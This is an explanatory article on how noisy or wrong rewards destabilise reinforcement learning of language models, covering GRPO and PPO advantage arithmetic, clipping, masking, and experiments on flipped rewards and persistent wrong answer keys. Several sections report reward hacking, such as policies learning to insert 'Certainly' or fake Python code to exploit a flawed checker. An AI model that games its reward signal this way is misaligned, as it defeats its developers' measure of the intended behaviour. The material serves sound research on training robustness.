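# Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning of generative models: how they destabilise training, and when masking helps

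## How rewards train a generator, and how noise gets in

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer grades it, and an optimiser changes the model to make well-graded outputs more likely. Developers apply it to generative models, which write text and code or draw pictures, after the models have learned to imitate a large body of examples. Imitation gives a model a wide range of possible outputs, and reinforcement learning then shifts probability towards those the scorer rewards, such as correct answers, working code or pictures that match their captions.

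The scorer may be a small program that compares a final answer with an answer key, or a set of unit tests, which run code on known inputs. It may also be a reward model, a network trained on preferences or labels to score outputs, or a judge, a general-purpose model instructed to grade them. A program or model that marks outputs right or wrong is called a verifier, and training on its marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

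All of these scorers make mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares strings and can reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the key reads (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. The optimiser has no information about quality except the score, so a wrong score affects training in the same way as a correct one.

### The training loop

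The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A language model generates an output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. In each round of training, the policy samples complete outputs, called rollouts, for a batch of prompts, and the scorer gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm uses these rewards to compute each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than expected. The optimiser then makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The next round samples from the updated policy.

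In symbols, the update is the average over all sampled tokens of

A × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where π is the policy, A is the advantage, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the log-probability of that token fastest. The advantage enters only as a multiplier: its sign decides whether the token goes up or down, and its size decides how hard the push is. Any error in the reward has to reach the policy through this one number.

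The two standard algorithms differ in how they form the expectation behind "better than expected". Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partial output will eventually earn. At each step PPO computes a surprise,

δ = reward + γ × (critic's prediction after the step) − (critic's prediction before it)

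and the advantage is the sum of the surprises from that step onwards, with later ones shrunk by powers of a factor γλ between 0 and 1.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without the critic. A critic is usually another network about as large as the policy, so it costs a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train for language, because the scorer typically gives one reward at the last token and the critic has to be accurate at every token before it. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation:

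Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of rollout i then gets the same Aᵢ. With groups of 64 rollouts, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

Replacing the critic with a group mean makes the baseline more sensitive to individual reward errors. A critic fits its predictions to rewards from many prompts and many rounds, so random errors tend to average out. The mean of a small group includes every error in that group, so one wrong mark among eight shifts the baseline for all eight by an eighth of a point and also changes the divisor.

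Both algorithms limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Sampling is expensive, so it is tempting to take several optimisation steps on the same rollouts, but Schulman and colleagues found that doing this naively often produced destructively large updates. Their remedy tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the rollout was sampled, and maximises

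min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

with ε often set to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable as it was, or one with a negative advantage has fallen to 0.8 times, the expression goes flat and the token gets no further push. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, which a disastrous result on a single task dragged below zero.

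Clipping limits how far an update is encouraged to move a token's probability, but it doesn't correct an update in the wrong direction. In *DAPO*, a widely used training recipe for reasoning models, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that with ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the ceiling would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A mistaken reward therefore moves an unlikely token only a little in one round, but if the mistake recurs in the next round, the clip starts again from the new value. Clipping also has no effect at the first step after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* reports exactly one update per round, so clipping gave that run no protection against a bad advantage.

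### A clean group of eight

Suppose that the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, one of them is correct, and the verifier marks all eight properly. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or +2.65. Each wrong answer gets −0.125 / 0.331, or −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, so one strong push upwards balances seven weak pushes downwards. (Some code, including the normalisation code that Plesner and colleagues recovered for their runs, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root. The figures are then +2.47 and −0.35.)

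If a share p of the group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p). GRPO then gives each rewarded rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each unrewarded one an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). When four of eight rollouts are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. When seven are right, the one failure gets −2.65. The advantage is largest in magnitude when one rollout's reward differs from all the others, so a single wrong reward in an otherwise uniform group of eight gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65.

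When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. Nearly equal rewards are also a problem. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis et al., 2025) proves a lower bound on how much a GRPO update improves the expected reward. The bound subtracts a term that scales with (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. As σ approaches zero, that term dominates and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Implementations usually add a small constant to the formula's denominator to keep the division finite.

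### The shape of the noise

A reward is in error when it differs from what a perfect scorer would have given. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a disagreement between the proxy reward, which is used in training, and the ground truth reward, which defines what the developers want. In RLVR, according to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), the disagreement can arise because the answer key is wrong or because the program that compares outputs with the key is wrong. Wrong keys are harder to find than faults in the comparison, which engineers can often repair. Yu and colleagues, for instance, rewrote their maths problems so that every answer is an integer. Where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19, an answer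 a parser can hardly get wrong.

What the error does to training depends less on its origin than on its structure, and the structure varies along three axes.

Reward errors can be resampled or persistent. Resampled errors arise afresh each time the scorer evaluates an output, so an answer that loses its reward once may get it the next time, and over many encounters the policy learns from roughly the average reward. Persistent errors attach to a prompt or a kind of output. A wrong answer key, for example, gives the same wrong verdict on every pass through the data, so more training does not average the error out, and the policy can learn it. This difference explains at least part of the apparent contradiction between the titles of Plesner and colleagues' paper and Zhu and Kang's. Plesner and colleagues redraw the noise at every encounter in their controlled experiments, which they say do not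 model persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang study answer keys that stay wrong, and they object to evidence from random flips because practical verifiers are mostly deterministic rules.

A scorer makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The noise is symmetric when the two error rates are equal. Real scorers usually make one kind of error more often. A string comparison's errors are almost all false negatives, while a lenient judge tends towards false positives. Even at equal rates, false positives outnumber false negatives when most outputs are wrong. If 100 of 800 rollouts are correct and a verifier errs 10% of the time in both directions, it rejects 10 correct answers and accepts 70 wrong ones, so 70 of the 160 rewarded answers are wrong.

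Errors can be **independent or shared**. Independent errors affect rollouts separately and scramble their ranking within a group, whereas a shared error, such as a wrong answer key, affects the whole group. Plesner and colleagues tested this distinction on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They arranged each group's results in a grid, with a row for each rollout and a column for each test, and flipped single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid. At the same flip probability p, all four schemes turn a true reward r into the same expected reward, p + (1 − 2p)r. They can still train the model differently, because GRPO normalises each group after the flips, and equal average rewards do not produce equal average advantages. A verifier's overall accuracy, the figure developers most often quote, does not show where its errors fall on any of the three axes.

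### Random error and reward hacking

A policy cannot exploit scoring errors that are equally likely on every output. Reward hacking requires errors that correlate with some feature of the output, such as a confident tone or a trick that passes the tests, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. If a scorer overrates one kind of bad answer and the policy occasionally writes one, that answer gets a positive advantage, so the policy writes more like it. The scorer's error rate on the policy's output then rises, even though the scorer has not changed.

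Shang and colleagues give this feedback a mathematical form. They analyse a much simplified policy with a single prompt, a finite set of outputs and exact gradients. When the outputs share no features, the score that determines an output's probability (its logit) grows at the rate

π(output) × A(output)

The factor π makes errors on very rare outputs almost harmless. If the wrongly scored outputs are improbable enough at the start, training on the flawed reward provably stays close to training on the true one for a given length of time. Once an output is common, the same factor makes its probability grow faster. Some errors are useful, because a mediocre answer can attract so much probability that the policy stalls there, and wrongly giving that answer a low score can prevent this. How far these results apply to full-sized language models is an open question, but they are a good reason to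 judge a scorer by which outputs the policy produces as well as by its error rate.

Researchers can detect reward hacking in a real run by comparing the scorer's reward with a better measure that is not used in training. Plesner and colleagues did this with two judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the score from running the tests peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. The same policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with error-free rewards. The smaller judge's result looks like reward hacking, but there was only one run per judge, the reward was measured on training problems and the test score on validation problems, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

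### What instability looks like

Training is unstable when it breaks down partway or when its outcome depends heavily on chance. The clearest sign is a collapse, in which the reward or the accuracy climbs and then drops, sometimes to below where it started. When Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with random ones, accuracy collapsed by the end of the second pass through the data, and the resulting models scored 6.7–27.8% below the untrained base model. Another sign is a gradient spike, in which the update at one step is far larger than at neighbouring steps and can undo many good ones.

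Engineers also watch entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In their first runs, Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly until the answers in some groups were nearly identical. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical answers, because they earn identical rewards and so have no advantage. Very high entropy tends to come with gibberish and repetition. Answers can also shrink towards bare guesses or grow uncontrollably long. Yu and colleagues read length together with validation accuracy, because answers sometimes stop growing or get shorter in healthy runs too.

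The last sign appears only when someone repeats the run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with whole-group flips, the standard deviation of the best score across seeds was 0.010 with clean rewards, 0.035 when 40% of groups were flipped and 0.113 at 50%. These estimates are rough because each setting had only four seeds, but a tenfold increase is hard to attribute to chance.

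None of these signs proves that the rewards are causing the problem. Yu and colleagues attributed their falling entropy to the upper clip, which limits how much unlikely tokens can gain in probability. Raising its ε from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the entropy up.

Training can also run smoothly and still produce a worse model. Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on answer keys made up entirely of the model's own earlier wrong answers. The average reward was 149% higher than in training on correct keys, because the model already tended to give those answers, but its final accuracy was 8–10% below that of the cleanly trained model. Entropy was 9% lower on average, which nobody would notice without a clean run for comparison. Anyone who watched only the reward would have picked the damaged run, so smoother training curves are not enough to show that a remedy has repaired the model.

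### What a mask takes out

Masking excludes tokens, rollouts or groups with unreliable rewards from the update. The most direct form multiplies a rollout's loss by zero, as Yu and colleagues do for answers that hit the length limit. A second form sets the rollout's advantage to zero, which removes the reward's contribution to the update but leaves any other terms in the objective. The original GRPO, for example, also penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, and this penalty still applies to a rollout with zero advantage but not to one with zero loss. The coarsest form drops whole groups. Yu and colleagues drop every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keep sampling until the batch is full again.

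The effect of a mask depends on whether it acts before or after the advantages are computed. In the earlier group of eight, a filter might remove the one correct answer because its format looks suspicious. If it does so after the advantages are computed, the seven wrong answers keep their advantages of −0.38 each, and the update makes them less likely without making a correct answer more likely. If it does so before, the seven remaining rewards are all zero, so the advantages are zero too and the model learns nothing from the group.

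Reweighting is milder than masking. It multiplies each advantage by a trust weight between 0 and 1, so a doubtful rollout counts for less without being dropped. Reward correction keeps the rollout but changes its reward, using a model of how the scorer errs. This requires more knowledge than masking, which needs only a way to tell which rewards are suspect. Zhu and Kang note that the correction methods proposed for RLVR assume that errors occur independently and at rates that can be estimated.

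Masking increases variance and can introduce bias. The variance of an average over independent rollouts is inversely proportional to their number, so discarding a quarter of otherwise equal rollouts raises it by a third. The discarded rewards must have been bad enough to justify that increase. Dropping rollouts at random would shrink the expected update but keep its direction, whereas a mask that depends on the output changes what the policy is optimising. If the doubtful rewards all fall on long proofs and the mask removes them, the policy learns only from short proofs, and its long proofs change only through what they have in common with the short ones. Removing only the rejections among the long proofs is worse, because long proofs can then gain probability from a good reward but never lose it from a bad one. Dropping groups in which all rewards are equal avoids this bias, since their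 advantages were already zero.

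## Rewards flipped at random in maths and code training

The simplest way to study an unreliable scorer is to take a reliable one and flip some of its rewards at random. The experimenter then knows the error rate exactly and can repeat the training without flips for comparison.

In the earlier group of eight answers, only one is correct. If the verifier also accepts one of the seven wrong answers, two rewards are 1, and each rewarded answer gets an advantage of √(0.75/0.25), or +1.73. The other six get −0.58. The correct answer's advantage is about a third smaller than it would be without the error, and the accepted wrong answer gets the same advantage. If the verifier instead rejects the correct answer, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect.

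A false positive has a larger effect in a group where every answer is wrong. Such a group would normally produce no update, but one mistaken reward gives a wrong answer the same +2.65 advantage that a lone correct answer would get. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 10%, 57% of all-wrong groups of eight contain at least one mistaken reward. Because the errors are random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be reinforced, and the effects cancel over many rounds, though they still add variance to every update.

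Masking can do little here, because nothing in the output shows that its reward was flipped at random. The developer could drop every group in which only one answer was rewarded. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and the verifier misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, only about one rewarded answer in twelve is correct. The filter would therefore mostly remove errors, but it would also remove most of the policy's few chances to learn to solve that prompt.

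### Why a flipped group still teaches something

The arithmetic is kinder when the errors strike a whole group together. Suppose that with probability p the verifier reverses every mark in a group, and otherwise marks all of it correctly. A reversed reward is 1 − r, and the group's mean becomes 1 minus the old mean. Subtracting one from the other gives

(1 − r) − (1 − mean) = −(r − mean)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. Averaged over the two cases, the advantage is

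E[A′] = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

Plesner and colleagues use this derivation to explain how a policy can learn from heavily corrupted rewards. As long as p is below 0.5, the average update is in the right direction. At p = 0.1, the correct answer in the group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 nine times in ten and −2.65 otherwise, which averages +2.12, or 80% of the clean value. An all-wrong group produces no update even when the verifier reverses its rewards, because all eight are still equal.

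The derivation depends on the standard deviation being the same in both cases. When each rollout's reward flips separately, the number of rewarded answers varies from draw to draw, and so does the standard deviation. Averaged over all possible flip patterns at p = 0.1, the correct answer's advantage is +1.86, or 70% of its clean value, although its average reward is the same as under whole-group flips.

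Normalisation can also reduce the harm from flipped rewards. Suppose that three unit tests score each program, that every program in the group passes all of them or none, and that each test's results reverse for the whole group with probability 0.1. If one test reverses, rewards of 1 and 0 become 2/3 and 1/3, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores the original advantages. The advantages change sign only if two or three tests reverse, which happens 2.8% of the time, so the average advantage is 94% of the clean one.

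Clipping breaks the 1 − 2p scaling even when whole groups flip. Suppose a token has a positive clean advantage and its probability has risen to 1.3 times its value at sampling, past an upper limit of 1.28. With clean rewards, the token gets no push. If the group flips, the advantage becomes negative, the upper limit no longer applies, and the token is pushed down. The average push is therefore negative, whereas scaling by 1 − 2p would give zero. The factor is exact only while the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling stays inside the clipping range, as it does at the first step after sampling. Even then, it applies to the gradient, not the final parameter change, because Adam, the optimiser in Plesner and colleagues' runs, rescales each gradient using a record of earlier ones.

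### Maths with 40% of questions flipped

The best-known result on random flips comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, May 2025), which trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 57,000 maths problems. Training used PPO with four rollouts per question, and each flip reversed the rewards for all four rollouts of a question. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, the reward carries no information about correctness, and training collapsed.

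PPO has no group divisor, but the same factor appears. If the critic has learned to predict the average noisy reward, subtracting its prediction leaves 1 − 2p times the clean advantage, which is a fifth at p = 0.4. Unlike in GRPO, a flip also affects questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. When all four answers are wrong and the flip rewards them, PPO makes all four more likely, while GRPO would do nothing.

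The 72% is harder to interpret as evidence about noise, because the same model did nearly as well with no correctness signal. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and gave a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 stock phrases of reasoning, such as "we know that", up to a total of 1. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the run with 40% flips, then fell as the model kept rethinking its solutions until it ran out of room to answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before reinforcement learning, which mainly drew the ability out. If so, most of the climb from 5% needs very little information from the verifier. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise less well, and Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models with strong reasoning ability.

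They also tested learned reward models on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. They trained reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, used each to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o compare the results on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, but beat the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%.

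Accuracy may not be the only cause. The weakest reward model's scores were also clustered near 0.5, with a variance of 0.067 against 0.194 for the best one, and Lv and colleagues could not separate the two effects. A reward model with 75% accuracy also differs from flipping a quarter of the rewards at random, because it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses. When Lv and colleagues added a small phrase bonus to responses scoring below 0.5, the gap between the 65% and 85% models shrank from 25% to 8%. The bonus went to both good and bad low-scoring responses, so it worked without identifying which scores were wrong.

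### Code with flipped test results

Plesner and colleagues ran the more careful test of how much noise GRPO tolerates. They trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. They measured progress on 90 other problems with unflipped test results. The model scored 0.487 on these before this training.

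In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups at eight rates, with three to six seeds per rate. They averaged the scores at two fixed points late in training instead of picking each run's best score, which could be high by chance.

| Groups flipped | Seeds | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
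| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average score drops by no more than one point with up to 20% noise, and by about two points at 30%. But the intervals allow for drops of nearly three points at 20% and more than four at 30%, so the experiment does not establish a safe level of noise. The intervals also reflect only variation between seeds, because every run used the same 90 problems. From 40% noise, the score clearly falls. At 50%, results vary so much between seeds that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

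With 40% noise, the share of problems the model solved on a single try peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with clean rewards. Given 16 tries, it solved 89.4% in both cases. The model trained on noisy rewards could still find the solutions, but it produced them less reliably.

These runs were easier to learn from than the flip rates suggest, because the flips never changed the −0.25 penalty for responses without a proper code block. Even at 50% noise, a group in which only some responses had code blocks therefore trained the policy to write them. Early responses often hit the length limit before reaching any code, so part of the improvement may be better formatting, but Plesner and colleagues could not measure how much.

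A small trial on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave similar scores with and without noise. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards, to 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and to 0.603 with 30% flipped. Each setting had one seed, and the runs used a different optimisation method from the coding runs, so they add only weak support.

### Flipping groups or single rollouts

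Plesner and colleagues also compared whole-group flips with their other ways of corrupting the grid of rollouts and tests, all at a 10% flip rate. The table gives each run's best score, averaged over seeds, for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which come from different developers.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B (seeds) | GLM4 9B (seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All tests for all rollouts | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
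| One test for all rollouts | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test for one rollout | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Flips shared by the whole group lower scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips applied to each rollout separately lower them by 3 to 4.6. The algebra suggests that this is because separate flips scramble the ranking within a group, shrink the average advantage more when correct answers are scarce, and produce updates in groups that should produce none. The size of the difference is uncertain because most cells have only one or two seeds, but it appears in both models.

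This conflicts with an argument by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping each answer's reward separately would hardly count as noise. They argued that rewarding only some of a model's correct answers makes rewards sparser and slows learning a little. That describes false negatives well, but separate flips also reward wrong answers, which the argument leaves out.

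Plesner and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. The experiments covered 25 combinations of the two error rates, but a single random draw for each error type applied to the whole group. If only the false-positive draw triggered an error, every program passed every test, and if only the false-negative draw did, every program failed. In both cases the rewards were equal and the advantages were zero. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty.

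### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat the two kinds of error separately. They summarise a verifier by Youden's index,

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When both kinds of error occur at rate p, J equals 1 − 2p, the factor from the whole-group derivation.

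A correct answer earns J more reward on average than a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so in a large group the advantages differ by J/σ. Rad and colleagues insert this gap into a simplified policy that chooses between a good and a bad answer to one prompt. If w is the probability of the bad answer and η the learning rate, then

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

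Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way w moves. If J is positive, w shrinks towards 0 and noise only changes the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is negative, w grows towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse. If J is 0, w does not move systematically. A penalty for drifting from a reference model keeps w from reaching 0 or 1, but it cannot make a policy learn from a verifier with negative J.

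They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with about 10,000 Python problems. They sampled rollouts in groups of eight, flipped each rollout's verdict separately at random, and ran every setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

The effects go in the directions the formula predicts, but their sizes do not all match. A verifier only slightly worse than chance should degrade the policy slowly, but this one destroyed almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer answers that exceeded the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered J further. The results also do not confirm the long-run prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning. The noisy policies were still behind after 1,410 steps,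 and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would catch up.

Two settings with J = 0.3 each had only one kind of error. A verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones brought the model to 16.0%, while one that accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones brought it to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues link this difference to a result about the end of training, where wrong answers die out faster if the verifier makes no false negatives. But that result favours the second verifier, which did worse.

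The start of training explains this better. When 12.8% of answers are correct, the lenient verifier rewards 74% of all answers and the strict one 4%, so σ is 0.44 and 0.19 respectively. The gap J/σ is therefore 0.68 for the lenient verifier and 1.56 for the strict one. In groups of eight, the figures are closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, because the strict verifier leaves most groups without any reward. At the same J, false positives should slow learning on hard prompts more than false negatives do, at least while most answers are wrong.

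### Errors that the policy can find

All of these experiments redraw the noise each time a problem comes up, so they cannot show, at any flip rate, what a policy learns from persistent errors, such as a wrong answer key or a verifier that consistently misjudges certain kinds of answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact checker is available, and deliberately made the checker err on outputs with a chosen feature. Flipping a moderate share of rewards at random only delayed learning, as in the earlier work. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

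False positives that followed a pattern did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with clean rewards. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy also levelled off. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

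The collapse shows a limit of Youden's index, J. A checker that rewards a keyword never rejects a correct answer, so J cannot fall below zero, and the formula does not predict a decline in accuracy. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. Here, the checker rewarded every answer with the keyword, but rewarded ordinary worked solutions only when they were right. The policy therefore earned more reward by switching to a style of answer that contained more arithmetic errors. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can follow even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

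Plesner and colleagues also tried two AI judges in place of the unit tests, and the judges' errors are closer to this case than to random flips. Each judge ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its replies, so its errors would tend to recur. The policy peaked at 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, both below the 0.880 it reached with 30% of groups reversed at random.

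Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so false negatives are unlikely to explain the weaker result. A larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. But that comparison is flawed because Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on programs written by the policy it had trained. A worse policy writes fewer correct programs, which raises the share of wrong ones among those accepted even if the judge is no more lenient.

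Real blind spots can be harder to exploit than a keyword. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study with a design fixed in advance, used unit tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. On average, the tests still distinguished right programs from wrong ones, and the wrong programs they accepted did not become more common in any of the three model families. But the leaks were spread unevenly across tasks. Tasks that were leaky for one family tended to be leaky for the others, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. A low average error rate can therefore hide individual problems on which the tests are much less reliable.

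## Wrong answer keys that stay wrong

Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the key gives 12, and in a group of eight the policy answers 15 five times, 12 once and something else twice. A correct key would give each 15 an advantage of +0.77. The wrong key gives the single 12 an advantage of +2.65 and every other answer −0.38, including the five correct ones. By the next pass through the data, the policy may answer 12 more often, and the key will reward it again.

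If none of the eight answers is 12, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. Yang, Zhu and colleagues therefore divide wrong keys into inactive ones, which the policy never produces, and active ones, which it sometimes produces and is then trained to repeat (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, 2026). In practice the difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any string some probability. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16.

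### Gains from incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made the best-known case that wrong keys hardly matter. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for maths, with several rewards. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and 300 steps of training on correct keys added 29.1 points. For the incorrect keys, they used the untrained model's most common answer to each question and kept only the questions where that answer was marked wrong. Training on these keys added 24.1 points. Rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer that the model put in a box, as its instructions required, added 13.8 points.

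The coin-toss rewards are drawn anew each time, so the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping. The upper clipping limit holds back unlikely tokens but not likely ones, so random updates tend to strengthen what the model already does. When they removed clipping, the gains were no longer consistent.

This model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. Under the spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. But code does not fully explain the gain from incorrect keys. When Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, while the incorrect keys still gave their full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder tests. They suggest that many wrong keys were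 close to the right answer, so the reasoning rewarded was mostly sound, and that the model also learned from them to state its answer in a readable form.

The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The Qwen baseline was also easy to beat. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a meaningless prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in the 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect an improvement in capability.

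### Checking whether the wrong keys were wrong

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect keys by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

They then rechecked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong key with that list, and GPT-5 checked for matches the symbolic checker had missed. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's decisions at a time and revised its instructions twice. They found no errors in the last 100, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

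This process removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 questions. Zhu and Kang describe the removed keys as correct, but some may have matched a mistake by GPT-5 Pro. They accepted that risk because wrongly dropping a question only makes the dataset smaller. Some correct keys may also remain in the cleaned set. If only 16.4% of the keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unlucky, or GPT-5 Pro may have missed some valid answers, which the check on GPT-5's matching would not necessarily reveal. If correct keys do remain, results from the cleaned set understate the damage from wrong ones.

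After training on the cleaned set of wrong keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, compared with 5.0 points lower in the original experiment. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, which are both sets of competition problems. The comparison with the box reward changed more. Incorrect keys beat it by about ten points in the original experiment, but after the cleaning they did no better and in some tests were up to 5.6 points worse.

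The removal of about 2,500 keys could explain much of the difference. Shao and colleagues also report that training on a single question with a correct key added 26.0 points. But the length of training differed too. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model trained on wrong keys peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct keys improved until about step 600. At 64 questions per step, the first pass through the data ends at step 200, so the decline began when the same wrong keys were repeated, as one would expect from persistent errors. A comparison at 300 steps therefore makes wrong keys look less harmful than one at 600.

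### How the damage grows

When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong answer keys with correct ones, average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with a drop of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that no level of noise is safe.

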